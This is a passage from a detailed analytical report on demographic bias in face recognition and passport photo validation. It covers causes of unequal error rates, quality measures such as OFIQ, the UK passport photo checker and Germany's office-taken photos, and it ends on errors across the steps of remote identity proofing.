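Later trials covered more algorithms. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) fitted a separate statistical model to each of 148 combinations of camera and algorithm, using data from 422 volunteers one year and 560 the next. Skin lightness improved the fit in 61% of the models, and race in only 6%. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022), a set of slides, reports that skin tone affected scores in 85 of 158 combinations. It did so among volunteers who identified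 as Black but not among those who identified as white. These findings are mostly about differences in scores, which don't always lead to errors.

Skin colour can also cause a failure before the system produces any score. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, asked 624 volunteers to use two kiosks intended for travellers. The first kiosk failed to capture 2 people and the second 44. The researchers measured skin lightness with a colour meter and estimated its effect on the second kiosk while holding other factors constant. The predicted failure rate was 0.45% for the lightest skin and 8.03% for the darkest. Glasses raised the predicted rate from 1.43% to 9.04%, and head coverings had a similar effect.

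The researchers then looked for the faulty component. The second kiosk detected faces with an old method from OpenCV, a free software library, so they ran that method and two others on the first kiosk's images.

| Face detector | Failures on kiosk images | Failures on controlled portraits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's older method | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib, another free library | 4.02% | 0% |
| A neural network | 0% | 0% |

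With the older OpenCV method, the predicted failure rate on the kiosk images ranged from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. With the Dlib detector, predicted failures rose from 0.02% to 22.80% across the range of heights. This comparison comes much closer to isolating a cause than the earlier correlations, because only the detector changed, not the images. The controlled portraits show that a supplier could miss the problem entirely by testing on good photos.

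### Hair, glasses and the age of the photo

Women often have a higher false non-match rate (FNMR) than men, and hair seems to explain much of the difference. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame review their experiments in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). In MORPH, a public collection of US mugshots, the visible face filled 25% to 45% of the image for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces, and their faces also tended to be smaller.

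The researchers masked every image to a common area and matched each woman's photo with a man's photo that showed nearly the same parts of the face. The FNMR for Black and white women was then equal to or slightly lower than the rate for men. In a separate set of photos of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close. This method isolates the effect of visible face area fairly well, but it can't separate hairstyle from face shape, and choosing matching photos also changed which men were in the test. The false match rate (FMR) remained higher for women, so that difference must have another cause.

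The time between photos matters too. Sirotin and Vemury found that sex affected scores in 46% of their models when the reference photos came from earlier days. With good same-day reference photos, the share fell by more than half. *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023), a Biometric Update news report on the department's later study of 158 combinations, says women had lower scores in three-quarters of the models and eyewear lowered scores in 96%. The suggested explanation for women's lower scores is that women change their styling more often. The same-day comparison is consistent with this, but it removes changes in make-up, hair and age all at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. Passport checks also can't rely on same-day photos, because a passport photo may be ten years old.

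Image quality probably doesn't explain every difference in false non-matches. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) describes a test of five algorithms on images balanced for quality. At a single threshold, the share of same-person pairs that matched was on average 15 percentage points lower for Asian women than for white men. This suggests the gap came from the algorithms, or from something about the images that the quality measure missed.

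### Why strangers match

The evidence is against darker skin as a cause of false matches. The Florida and Notre Dame researchers tested it within one group, Black men in the MORPH mugshots, to keep race and sex constant. They compared pairs of different men whose scores were high enough to be false matches at an FMR of one in 10,000 with pairs from the middle of the score range. Three observers rated the men's skin on a six-step scale. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have had darker skin, but the ratings were almost the same in both sets. This was true for two algorithms, and again after the researchers corrected the colours and used six observers. Very few of the men had ratings in the two lightest steps, so the experiment can't rule out an effect across the full range of human skin.

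The same team also used images of 583 women and 480 men to check whether face size and shape explain women's higher false match rate (FMR). Face width, variation in face height and facial proportions made no noticeable difference.

A more promising explanation is that people of the same sex and origin share features that algorithms use. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial face recognition algorithms on images of 333 people. All five gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people who shared a sex and race, while a commercial iris recognition algorithm did not. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which separates scores into independent patterns, to find patterns that grouped people by race and sex. On average, this grouping accounted for 10% of the variation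 in the face scores, but less than 2% in the iris scores.

When the researchers removed the patterns that grouped people in this way, the scores of similar and dissimilar strangers moved closer together. The scores of same-person and different-person pairs also moved closer together, so the algorithms would have made more mistakes. The researchers consider this loss of accuracy modest and want developers to build algorithms that ignore such patterns. But they only recalculated a table of scores, and nobody knows how well a product built to ignore these patterns would perform.

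Shared features explain why two Nigerian women get a higher similarity score than a Nigerian woman and a Polish man, but not why they get a higher score than two Polish women. The Florida and Notre Dame researchers found that an algorithm's templates for different women are closer together than its templates for different men, and concluded that women's faces are more alike. That conclusion is somewhat circular, because the measure of likeness comes from the algorithm. The finding could equally mean that the algorithm is worse at telling women apart.

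For East Asian faces, training data looks like the better explanation. As the previous section described, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on these faces, which would be surprising if the faces were harder to tell apart. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a proxy for the people in its training images. But they never saw those images, so this evidence suggests but doesn't prove that training data caused the difference.

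In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained the same kind of network on sets with different proportions of men and women. The table shows the accuracy on white people's mugshots for five training sets, all with the same number of people and the same number of images. The figures are from *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*.

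| Training images | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 90.91% | 97.71% |
| 75% women | 98.59% | 97.57% |
| Half and half | 99.24% | 97.45% |
| 75% men | 99.21% | 96.51% |
| All men | 99.50% | 94.94% |

The mix of men and women in the training data clearly affects accuracy, since leaving either sex out made results for that sex much worse. But a gap remained when the numbers were equal. It was smallest when women made up 75% of the data, though accuracy for men was then lower than with an equal split.

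The evidence on race is more limited. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2019) found that one network separated same-person from different-person pairs at least as well for African Americans as for white people, although its training data had not been balanced. African Americans still had more false matches when the same threshold was used for both groups, so a network can distinguish people well within each group and still produce unequal errors.

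Age is the least understood of these factors. NIST found more false matches among children and the elderly, and Sirotin and Vemury found that photos of the same person got lower similarity scores when the person was older, but neither study tested a cause. Sirotin and Vemury tentatively list the training data as a possible reason.

### The study that found no difference on passport photos

A November 2026 study by Geradts, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, seems to contradict NIST's finding that false match rates differ even on good portraits. Geradts tested eight face recognition systems, including one commercial product used in forensic work. He generated passport photos, everyday scenes, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video of 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. On the passport photos, the differences between groups were negligible.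 On the CCTV and video images, false matches were two to three times as common as average among people of Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian ancestry, and very rare among Europeans.

Data from NIST (2019) suggest that good photos do not eliminate differences in false match rates between groups. These rates often differed by ten times or more, even on images that NIST describes as high-quality frontal portraits with white backgrounds, taken in immigration offices and close to the international passport standard.

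The disagreement can't be due to the algorithms, because Geradts also ran his systems on photos of real people and found clear differences. The table shows his results for two of the collections he used, FairFace and RFW, where he compared different people only within the same group.

| Real photos | Systems tested | Highest group FMR ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, original quality | The commercial system | 8.7 |
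| FairFace, original quality | Seven open systems | 2.8–3.6 |
| FairFace, CCTV quality | Seven open systems | 3.2–3.9 |
| RFW, original quality | Six open systems | 6–19 |
| RFW, CCTV quality | Six open systems | 9–20 |

Poor photography is not the main reason for the differences in false matches. Making the real photos worse increased the differences only slightly. On the artificial images, correcting for quality, sex, age, glasses, headwear and facial hair reduced the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of different people by only about a sixth.

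The thresholds may explain a little of the difference. Geradts set a separate one for each type of image, so that one in 1,000 of all different-person pairs matched, while NIST's overall FMR was 3 in 100,000. Stricter thresholds tend to produce larger ratios between groups. For example, if scores for different-person pairs follow a bell curve in two groups, but group B's scores are half a standard deviation higher, then at a threshold that gives group A an FMR of one in 1,000, group B's is about 5 times as high. At a threshold that gives group A one in 100,000, group B's is about 8 times as high. This effect is far too small for NIST's differences to disappear at a threshold as loose as Geradts's.

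The artificial faces are probably the main explanation. The image generator made some groups too uniform, so Geradts removed anyone whose passport photo was too similar to another person's. With one generator, this removed 70% of the West African candidates and 26% of the Northern European ones. Those people were the most likely to cause false matches on passport photos, so the filter may have removed much of the difference between groups that the passport test was supposed to measure.

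Geradts warns that artificial faces can show the direction of a difference but not its exact size, and one of his main measures of the difference roughly halved with a second generator. FairFace and RFW don't consist of passport photos either. NIST's real portraits are much better evidence for a passport office, and they show that good photos alone won't equalise false matches.

### What can reduce the differences

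The most straightforward way to reduce false non-matches and failed captures is to capture better images. Sirotin and Vemury suggest adjusting the lighting and the camera's position and asking people to remove their glasses. Vemury and Sirotin also report that the volunteers' skin had a measured lightness of 23 to 66, while the relevant squares on a classic colour chart cover only 36 to 65. A technician could therefore calibrate a camera without checking it on the darkest skin. Replacing an old face detector should be cheap, since the better neural network in the kiosk experiment also runs in OpenCV.

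Staff can take over when automatic capture fails. MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, reports that a prototype for airport security captured faces in 88% to 97% of attempts, with less success for people with darker skin. The department responsible for the prototype is adding a manual option while it evaluates new algorithms. A benefits office that relies on selfies has less control because it can't set the lighting in people's homes, but it can choose a better detector and give clearer instructions.

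Changing the training data could reduce both errors, but it has drawbacks. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, found that most training remedies use balanced collections or add artificial images. If developers balance a collection by discarding images, accuracy may fall for everyone. When Albiero and colleagues removed men's images from their best training set until the sexes were equally represented, accuracy on white women's mugshots fell from 99.39% to 99.09%, and men's fell too. In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024), a network trained on a demographically balanced set had 16.19% lower accuracy than one trained on another common collection, but the two collections differ in other ways, so balance may not be the reason. Developers can avoid discarding data by collecting more images of under-represented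 people, but this is expensive and raises privacy problems. The Federation of American Scientists adds that training sets are so large that developers have difficulty even knowing who is in them.

Score normalisation adjusts each score without using information about which group a person belongs to. The system compares the new photo with a fixed set of photos of strangers, then calculates how many standard deviations its score against the passport photo is above the average of those scores. Suppose one person's new photo scores 0.10 on average against the strangers, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 0.35 against the passport photo is then 5 standard deviations above the average. If another person's photo averages 0.20 with the same standard deviation, a score of 0.35 is only 3 standard deviations above the average. With a threshold of 4, only the first person would match.

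Geradts tested this with 600 artificial faces of mixed origin as the strangers. On RFW, the ratio of the highest group false match rate to the lowest fell from 6–19 to 4–9. A variant that used only the 100 most similar strangers worked better in some tests, but it slightly widened the gap between women and men on another image collection. On real surveillance images, the variant also wrongly treated 4% to 7% of different-person pairs as evidence of a match. An agency would therefore have to test the method on its own images and set a new threshold.

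Search algorithms have an advantage here because the database gives them many other faces for comparison. Grother and colleagues found that some of these algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable differences in false positives, so large differences are not inevitable in searches.

A stricter threshold for everyone is simpler. In the bell-curve example, moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one cuts group B's FMR from about 48 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 10,000, although the ratio between the groups grows. This is worthwhile if the aim is to stop impostors, but the system will also reject more honest users, starting with those whose photos are poor. An agency can reduce these rejections by buying a more accurate algorithm, but it still has to test it on each group. In Geradts's tests, the newest system was the most accurate on CCTV stills but had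 the largest group differences on video.

Another option, suggested by Grother and colleagues, is to combine face and iris recognition. This makes sense because the iris scores in Howard's experiment depended little on race and sex. But passport photos don't provide iris scans, so a government would have to collect those scans from everyone.

Separate thresholds for each group would address the unequal false match rates most directly. Drozdowski and colleagues describe methods that choose a threshold from a person's demographic attributes. Grother and colleagues consider setting thresholds for individual users but reject the idea. Geradts objects to the related practice of calibrating scores by group because somebody has to know and verify each person's group. In his study, calibrating by group also didn't improve overall performance.

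To set a separate threshold for each ethnic group, an agency would have to ask people for their ethnicity or guess it from their faces, because a passport records sex, age and place of birth but not ethnicity. It would still have no obvious threshold for someone of mixed descent. If people chose their own group, an impostor might be able to pick the one with the lowest threshold. The legal objections are at least as serious. Racial or ethnic origin is specially protected data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and an agency that demanded a higher score from someone because of their ethnicity would be treating them less favourably, even if it did so to protect them from impostors.

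## Passport photo validation and wrongful rejections

A compliance check can wrongly reject a passport photo before any faces are compared. Rejected applicants usually learn that their photo is of "poor quality", and part of the problem is that this phrase has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of quality

A photo is compliant if it meets the document rules, and it has utility if it will help an algorithm match the person later. ISO/IEC 29794-1, the general standard on biometric quality, defines utility as the predicted contribution of a single image to a system's performance (Ngan, 2021). In everyday use, quality means that a photo looks good to people.

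A portrait with a broad smile may be easy to match, but it breaks the rule on neutral expressions. A sharp photo taken in front of a bookcase breaks the rule on backgrounds, although the bookcase has little to do with recognising the face.

A face image that fails passport photo rules can still work for automated matching. Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances* describes an internal test by Innovatrics, a face recognition company. To fit a face into a QR code, the company compressed an image of 112 by 112 pixels from 37,632 bytes to about a thousand. At a false match rate of one in a million, the false non-match rate on visa photos rose from 0.28% to at most 1.2%, so even the worst compression method matched almost 99% of genuine pairs. No passport office could accept such an image, since the rules require at least 90 pixels between the eyes and the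 whole picture is only 112 pixels wide.

A low score can also reflect the person rather than the photography. In *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*, Busch (2026) distinguishes defects caused by the camera or the person's behaviour from those caused by physical features, such as scars and eczema. An office therefore can't resolve every low score by asking for better lighting.

### The rules and the tests

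The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, makes the face image the main biometric in passports. Its Document 9303 covers how a passport chip stores the image. *Deep Data Hiding for ICAO-Compliant Face Images* (Rodriguez Chivata, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) points out that the document doesn't prescribe pose, resolution or compression. ICAO covered those in a separate 2018 technical report on portrait quality.

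That report calls for a full frontal face with the head upright, a neutral expression with the mouth closed, even lighting without strong shadows, and a plain, light background. It recommends 120 pixels between the eyes and requires at least 90. ICAO uses "shall" for obligations, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options, so software that treats every line as a pass-or-fail test is stricter than the guidance. According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2023), the 2019 standard ISO/IEC 39794-5 refines the requirements and will apply to electronic passports from 2030.

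ISO/IEC 29794-5, which ISO approved in 2025, gives programmers a measure for each aspect of a photo, such as pose, exposure or whether the mouth is closed, and a unified quality score for the whole image. The separate measures mostly check whether the photo meets the rules, while the unified score is meant to predict how well facial recognition will work with it. A photo can meet the rules and still get a low unified score, or break a rule and get a high one.

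Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ) is free software that implements the standard. The German Federal Office for Information Security leads the project, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, maintains the code. According to Biometric Update's *eu-LISA takes on maintenance responsibilities for OFIQ*, EU rules require face images in the Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers from outside the EU, to follow the standard's guidelines.

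NIST tests software of this kind in an evaluation called Specific Image Defect Detection. To establish the correct answers, NIST places cameras at known angles, measures some photos by hand, and adds blur or exposure faults to others. Some of the test sets are small. In the 2023 report by Yang and colleagues, the test for open eyes used 107 images and the test for open mouths used 145. Split evenly among five demographic groups, those sets would provide only about 21 and 29 images per group, too few to detect any but very large differences. NIST has since added demographic analysis to the report, including results for the unified score.

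*FaceQvec* (2021), which describes a set of 25 compliance tests, reports that the image collections contained practically no photos that broke certain rules. For those rules, a developer can measure wrongful rejections but not how many bad photos get through.

Wrongful rejections also increase with the number of tests. If software runs ten independent tests and each wrongly flags 1% of compliant photos, 9.6% of compliant photos will fail at least one. With 20 tests, 18.2% will. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that each of its ten tests passes 99% of compliant photos, even though the full check rejects nearly one in ten.

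### How the software measures a face

OFIQ first finds the face, locates landmarks such as the edges of the lips, aligns the image and divides it into regions, as Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* explains. All its later checks depend on these steps, so one misplaced landmark can make a closed mouth register as open.

**Mouth.** *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) defines mouth openness as the largest vertical gap between the lips divided by the distance from the chin to the eyes. If that distance is 100 pixels, a gap of 8 pixels gives 0.08, Yang's example of a value that should prompt the message "Close mouth". But a closed mouth also scores 0.08 if the software places the upper lip's landmark 4 pixels too high and the lower lip's 4 pixels too low. Because this error counts part of the lips as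 a gap, it would probably affect people with full lips most, especially in photos with little contrast around the mouth.

NIST measures how open the eyes are by the distance between the eyelids, scaled so that the size of the image doesn't matter. A single threshold has to work for people whose open eyes differ in height. If one person's open eyes score 0.10 and another's score 0.06, a threshold of 0.07 would flag the second person every time, and a threshold of 0.05 would pass the first person with eyes half closed.

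In December 2016, New Zealand's passport photo checker rejected an Asian man's photo because it classified his open eyes as closed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 87* lists 20 news reports of the case. A single rejection can't show how often the error happens, but there was apparently little the man could have done to avoid it.

**Head pose.** Software describes pose with three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nodding) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder). An error of a few degrees in the estimate can put a frontal face over the limit. The true angle can also be hard to establish. In March 2024 NIST corrected its results for one set of pitch images because its own reference angles had a systematic offset. People who physically can't hold their heads upright will fail even when the estimate is accurate, so they need an exception to the rule.

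**Exposure.** Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment*, describe the calculations in a draft of the standard. For underexposure, the software gives each pixel a brightness from 0 to 255 and finds v, the share of pixels at 25 or below:

Underexposure score = 100 × (1 − v)

If 30% of the skin pixels in a well-lit photo fall in the dark range because the person has dark skin, the photo scores 70. A pale face in a dim room with 30% of its skin pixels in that range gets the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish dark skin from poor lighting.

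Dynamic range measures how widely the brightness values spread. With hᵢ as the share of pixels at brightness i, the software calculates the entropy H and multiplies it by 12.5:

H = −Σ hᵢ log₂ hᵢ

If the pixels spread evenly over all 256 levels, H is 8 and the score is 100. If they spread evenly over 64 levels, H is 6 and the score is 75, and over 32 levels the score is 62.5. A face whose pixels cover half as many levels therefore scores 12.5 points lower, whatever the reason. Kabbani and colleagues quote the draft's requirement that such algorithms "should be insensitive to demographic factors such as age, skin-tone or ethnicity". A measure that depends directly on skin brightness will have trouble meeting this requirement.

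**Background.** The software has to separate the person from the background before it can test whether the background is plain. White hair, a white headscarf and very pale skin contrast little with the light background that the rules require. If the software treats part of the person as background, it may classify a plain wall as not plain.

### Which groups get lower scores

Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) ran all of OFIQ's measures on four image collections and compared the results by skin tone, age and sex. Their paper, *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, is the broadest public study of OFIQ. To get reliable skin tones, they labelled 902 people by hand on the ten-step Monk scale, using photos of 19 other people as a reference.

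Most measures gave similar results for every group, but dynamic range and average brightness gave lower values for people with darker skin. The difference was clear even in a studio collection where everyone sat under the same lights, so bad photography can't explain it. There were no clear differences by sex or age, but the study covered only people aged 20 to 80, not children.

Gentric (2024), in *OFIQ Evaluation*, found that thresholds on the unified score discarded a larger share of women's images than men's. Gentric is chief AI scientist at Idemia, which sells face recognition, and had access to a passport chip photo and a live capture for each of 4 million people in an operational system. A threshold that discarded 1% of men's images discarded 2.7% of women's, and a looser one that discarded 0.1% of men's discarded 0.31% of women's. The gap was the same for passport photos and live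 captures.

Kabbani and colleagues could have missed a threefold difference because they looked at plots of whole distributions, whereas Gentric counted the lowest-scoring images, which are the ones a check rejects. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering women's scores by 0.4 standard deviations would raise a 1% discard rate to 2.7%. Gentric's other pair of figures implies a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations. Two curves that close together look much the same in a plot, particularly with a few hundred people. Gentric's method is the right one for measuring wrongful rejections.

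Gentric also tested eight smaller collections of around 10,000 images each, from border gates, mugshots and everyday photos. Software estimated each person's skin tone. Thresholds on the lighting measures that discarded 1% of images of lighter-skinned people discarded more than 20% of images of darker-skinned people. Kabbani and colleagues found problems with the same measures, and Gentric's results indicate how large those problems could be.

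The exact figures warrant caution. Idemia develops quality algorithms that compete with OFIQ. Gentric tested version 1.0.0 of OFIQ, and a developer of the software no longer recommends versions before 1.0.2, which fixed several errors. Some of the discarded images probably did break the rules. Gentric argues that a gap found in every collection must come from the algorithm, but Sirotin and Vemury warn that algorithm bias is hard to separate from image quality when quality varies between groups. Long hair, for instance, could affect women's photos in all eight collections.

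Neither study grouped people by eye shape. Gentric found no systematic difference in the unified score between mainly Asian and mainly white countries, but that score isn't a test of whether the eyes are open. The large collection also had too few African passports to draw any conclusion about them. Ten years after the New Zealand case, it is therefore still unclear how often software mistakes open eyes for closed ones in different groups.

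One possible fix is to measure lighting from the whites of the eyes. Kabbani and colleagues compared brightness distributions for one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Type of photo | Distance using facial skin | Distance using the whites of the eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Low dynamic range | 1.0 | 0.18 |
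| Overexposed | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Underexposed | 0.87 | 0.54 |

In artificially degraded photos of 102 people, measurements of the whites of the eyes predicted matching errors about as well as measurements of the skin. The improvement was smallest for underexposed photos, where dark skin causes the most confusion. The method could also create a new problem for people with narrow or bloodshot eyes, whose photos show less white.

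OFIQ 2.0, planned for 2027, will have new algorithms for underexposure, head pose and background. *Image Quality and Demographic Variability* (Busch, May 2026) still listed differences between groups among the open research tasks for that version.

### Whether a poor score predicts a failed match

A strict check would be easier to defend if the photos it rejected would otherwise have caused failures at the border. NIST tests this by discarding the images with the lowest quality scores and measuring how much the false non-match rate (FNMR) falls.

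Yang illustrates the method with eight pairs of photos. Their quality scores are 97, 94, 74, 68, 57, 32, 29 and 27, and the pairs that score 74, 32 and 27 fail to match. The FNMR is therefore three in eight, or 37.5%. Discarding the three lowest-scoring pairs removes two failures and one pair that matched. One failure remains among the other five, so the FNMR falls to 20%. If the quality scores had predicted failure perfectly, the three failed pairs would have scored lowest, and discarding them would have reduced the FNMR to zero.

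Real quality algorithms show the same pattern. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, with results from March 2025, uses 15 accurate face recognition algorithms and a threshold at which their FNMR is 1%. Ideally, discarding the worst 1% of images would remove every failure, but the quality algorithms don't always give low scores to the images that fail. They are better at finding the very worst images than the worst 5%. NIST computes quality only on the webcam photo from the airport, not on the application portrait, so a passport office can learn little from the test about the photos it has to judge.

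The US Department of Homeland Security published a more negative study in early 2026. Its researchers ran OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* summarises the results. The systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had rated as very low quality, and filtering by OFIQ's score did not substantially reduce errors. Taking another photo sometimes did not significantly improve quality. The researchers did think the score could help choose the best of several images.

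Christoph Busch, a co-author of both studies by Kabbani and colleagues, disputes how widely this applies. In Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*, he argues that the dataset's size and the choice of systems make the study less relevant to OFIQ's users, and that OFIQ performs best in NIST's comparisons. In an eu-LISA evaluation, OFIQ predicted the accuracy of the agency's matching system much better than the system supplier's own quality tool did.

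Even if OFIQ is the best predictor available, it can still be of little use, because good algorithms fail so rarely. In NIST's border comparison, the best algorithm fails to match 0.14% of genuine pairs. If a passport office refused the worst-scoring 1% of photos, and these included every photo that would later fail, 86% of the refused photos would still have matched.

Filtering works much better when many of the images are very poor. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (Ibrahim, Alawar and colleagues, 2025) used CCTV images of about 600 volunteers who walked past a camera. Keeping only clear, front-facing images cut false rejections from 13.19% to 0.04%. Filtering would probably help less with passport photos, because people who upload them are already facing the camera.

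The link between scores and failures may also be weaker for the people who get the low scores. When Kabbani and colleagues artificially reduced the dynamic range of photos, matching worsened less for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. They had only 17 darker-skinned people, so this needs repeating. Gentric's smaller collections are also consistent with this, since OFIQ's lighting measures would have discarded many of their images even though the images came from successful face recognition.

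Photo rules help officials who inspect passports by eye, as well as matching software. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, plans to improve the photos on its identity documents partly for this reason. Biometric Update's *UNHCR adopting biometric face image quality standard for refugee ID documents* quotes its concern that a poor photo can erode trust and lead to a refugee being denied entry or services. UNHCR says it is hard to measure photo quality consistently across its operations, and it doesn't seem to have published a test of whether its low-scoring photos fail to match.

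### The British photo checker

The best-documented case of wrongful rejections is in Britain, where the Home Office introduced an automated check for online passport photos in 2016. Before the launch, it carried out user research with people from a wide range of ethnic groups and found that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photo.

The public learned of this in 2019, when New Scientist reported on documents released under freedom of information law. The BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin* quotes the documents' explanation that "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy". Overall performance was the wrong measure, since the research had found problems for particular groups. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, said it was disappointed that the government had gone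 ahead, according to Biometric Update's *UK knowingly deploys biased facial recognition passport checking system*.

The complaints were about how the checker assessed the photos themselves. It rejected a photo of Joshua Bada, a young black man, because it misclassified his lips as an open mouth. Both headlines nevertheless call the checker facial recognition, and the BBC's article describes a comparison with a database.

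BBC journalists tested the checker with 1,130 photos of politicians from parliaments around the world, all of which they considered to meet the Home Office's standards (*UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women*, 2020). They recorded each politician's sex and skin tone, and did not submit any applications. The table shows how often the checker graded a photo as poor.

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
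|---|---|---|
| Women | 22% | 14% |
| Men | 15% | 9% |

Darker skin multiplied the flag rate by about 1.6 for both sexes, and being a woman multiplied it by about 1.5 for both skin tones. Together, these factors made the rate for darker-skinned women 2.4 times that for lighter-skinned men. If all the photos were compliant, every flag was a wrongful rejection, including those for 9% of the lighter-skinned men.

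Kirstie Whitaker of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reviewed the BBC's code and independently reproduced the results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but the design still has limits.

Each of the four groups had about 280 photos, so chance alone could move each percentage by three to five points. The gap between 22% and 9% is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between lighter-skinned women and men is less certain.

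A more serious problem is that skin tone varied with country. Parliaments have different photographers, lighting and backgrounds, so some of the difference between skin tones may come from how the photos were taken. The BBC also used the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. According to research that Kabbani and colleagues cite, it is a poor guide to skin tone. Official portraits of politicians are also not much like the photos people take at home, so the true rates for applicants could be higher or lower than the BBC's.

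The BBC's test also doesn't quite fit the Home Office's own research, which had found problems with both very light and very dark skin. In the test, photos of women with the lightest skin were only a quarter as likely to get a poor grade as photos of women with the darkest. The software may have changed by 2020, or very pale people may have trouble mainly with photos taken at home, where a phone's flash can easily wash out a face, rather than with those taken by a parliament's photographer.

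Applicants' experiences suggest that trying again doesn't help much. Elaine Owusu, a black student, uploaded five different photos, and each time the checker reported that her mouth looked open. Cat Hallam, who describes her complexion as dark-skinned, tried ten photos over a week and got a poor grade for all of them. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of failing, about one person in four million would fail ten times in a row. The software was much more likely misjudging the same features each time.

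Applicants can override a poor grade, and Owusu got her photo accepted after writing a note saying her mouth was closed. But the website warns people who do this that their application may run into problems, which will presumably persuade some of them to pay for a professional photo they don't need. A fair estimate of the harm would need, for each group, the number of people who override the check, the number whose photos an examiner then accepts, and the number who give up. The Home Office already has the examiners' decisions, so it should be able to produce at least part of this easily.

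In 2020 the Home Office said that more than nine million people had used the service and that its systems were improving. A member of the House of Lords later asked whether the government planned to review the algorithms to make sure they accounted for ethnic diversity. The Home Office replied that a leading technology provider had supplied the algorithm and that extensive testing had "optimised" it. The reply gave no test results and didn't mention ethnicity. No newer figures by skin tone or sex appear to be public, so the BBC's test is still the best evidence available, although the software it covered may no longer be in use.

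### Taking the photo at the office

Germany has largely stopped people from supplying their own photos for passports and identity cards, mainly to prevent them from submitting morphs, or blended faces. Since May 2025, with a transition period until the end of July, applicants have needed a digital photo from the issuing office or a registered photographer, who sends it through an encrypted cloud service.

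Many offices use a terminal called PointID from the Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints the documents. *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's answer to questions in parliament, says that about 4,950 of some 6,500 sites had one by June 2026. A photo at the office costs €6. Roughly 68% of photos still come from other sources, including about 40% that arrive through the cloud.

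Taking photos at an office removes several causes of failure. The lighting and background are the same for everyone, and staff can help people sit correctly, retake a photo immediately, and see for themselves whether somebody's mouth is closed.

The fixed terminal suits people from 1.20 to 2.10 metres tall, sitting or standing. Some municipalities have told parents that it doesn't work for children under six or shorter than 1.20 metres and have sent them to a photographer, who typically charges €10 to €30. The government says that smaller and taller people can use the terminal with help, such as a raised seat, and that the Bundesdruckerei has improved it for babies and toddlers. It adds that the company has had no increase in complaints about people of particular heights. But complaints are a weak measure, because parents who go to a photographer instead may never complain, and the government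 doesn't record how many people use a photographer for this reason.

Taking better photos also can't correct a biased measure. OFIQ's gaps persisted in Kabbani and colleagues' studio photos and in Gentric's live captures. Whether PointID has similar problems depends on its software and thresholds, which may differ from OFIQ's.

The terminals began entering service in February 2025, and the Federal Office for Information Security certified them on 18 February 2026. *Wer macht das Foto für den Personalausweis* (2026), an answer by Berlin's interior department (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport), gives the certification date and shows that the city's offices use equipment from several manufacturers. Neither government's answer gives rejection rates by skin tone, sex, age or eye shape, and no such figures for PointID appear to be public.

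## Online identity proofing: errors of the whole chain

Remote identity proofing lacks the controlled lighting and staff help of a passport office. Applicants photograph an identity document and their own face, usually at home with a phone, and software handles the remaining steps. The face comparison that NIST measures is the last of several steps, and failures often occur in an earlier one.

### How failures add up

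A genuine applicant has to get through five steps. The phone must capture a usable image of the document, and software must authenticate the document by checking that it is real and unaltered. The applicant must then take a usable selfie, pass a liveness check and pass face verification against the document photo. Failing any step normally ends the attempt.

Suppose each step passes 98% of genuine applicants and the failures are independent. The share who pass all five is:

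0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

Nearly one genuine applicant in ten fails, although no single step looks bad. A perfect matching algorithm would raise the pass rate only from 90.4% to 92.2%. If the liveness check passed 85% of people instead of 98%, the overall rate would drop to 78%, and perfect matching would raise it only to 80%.

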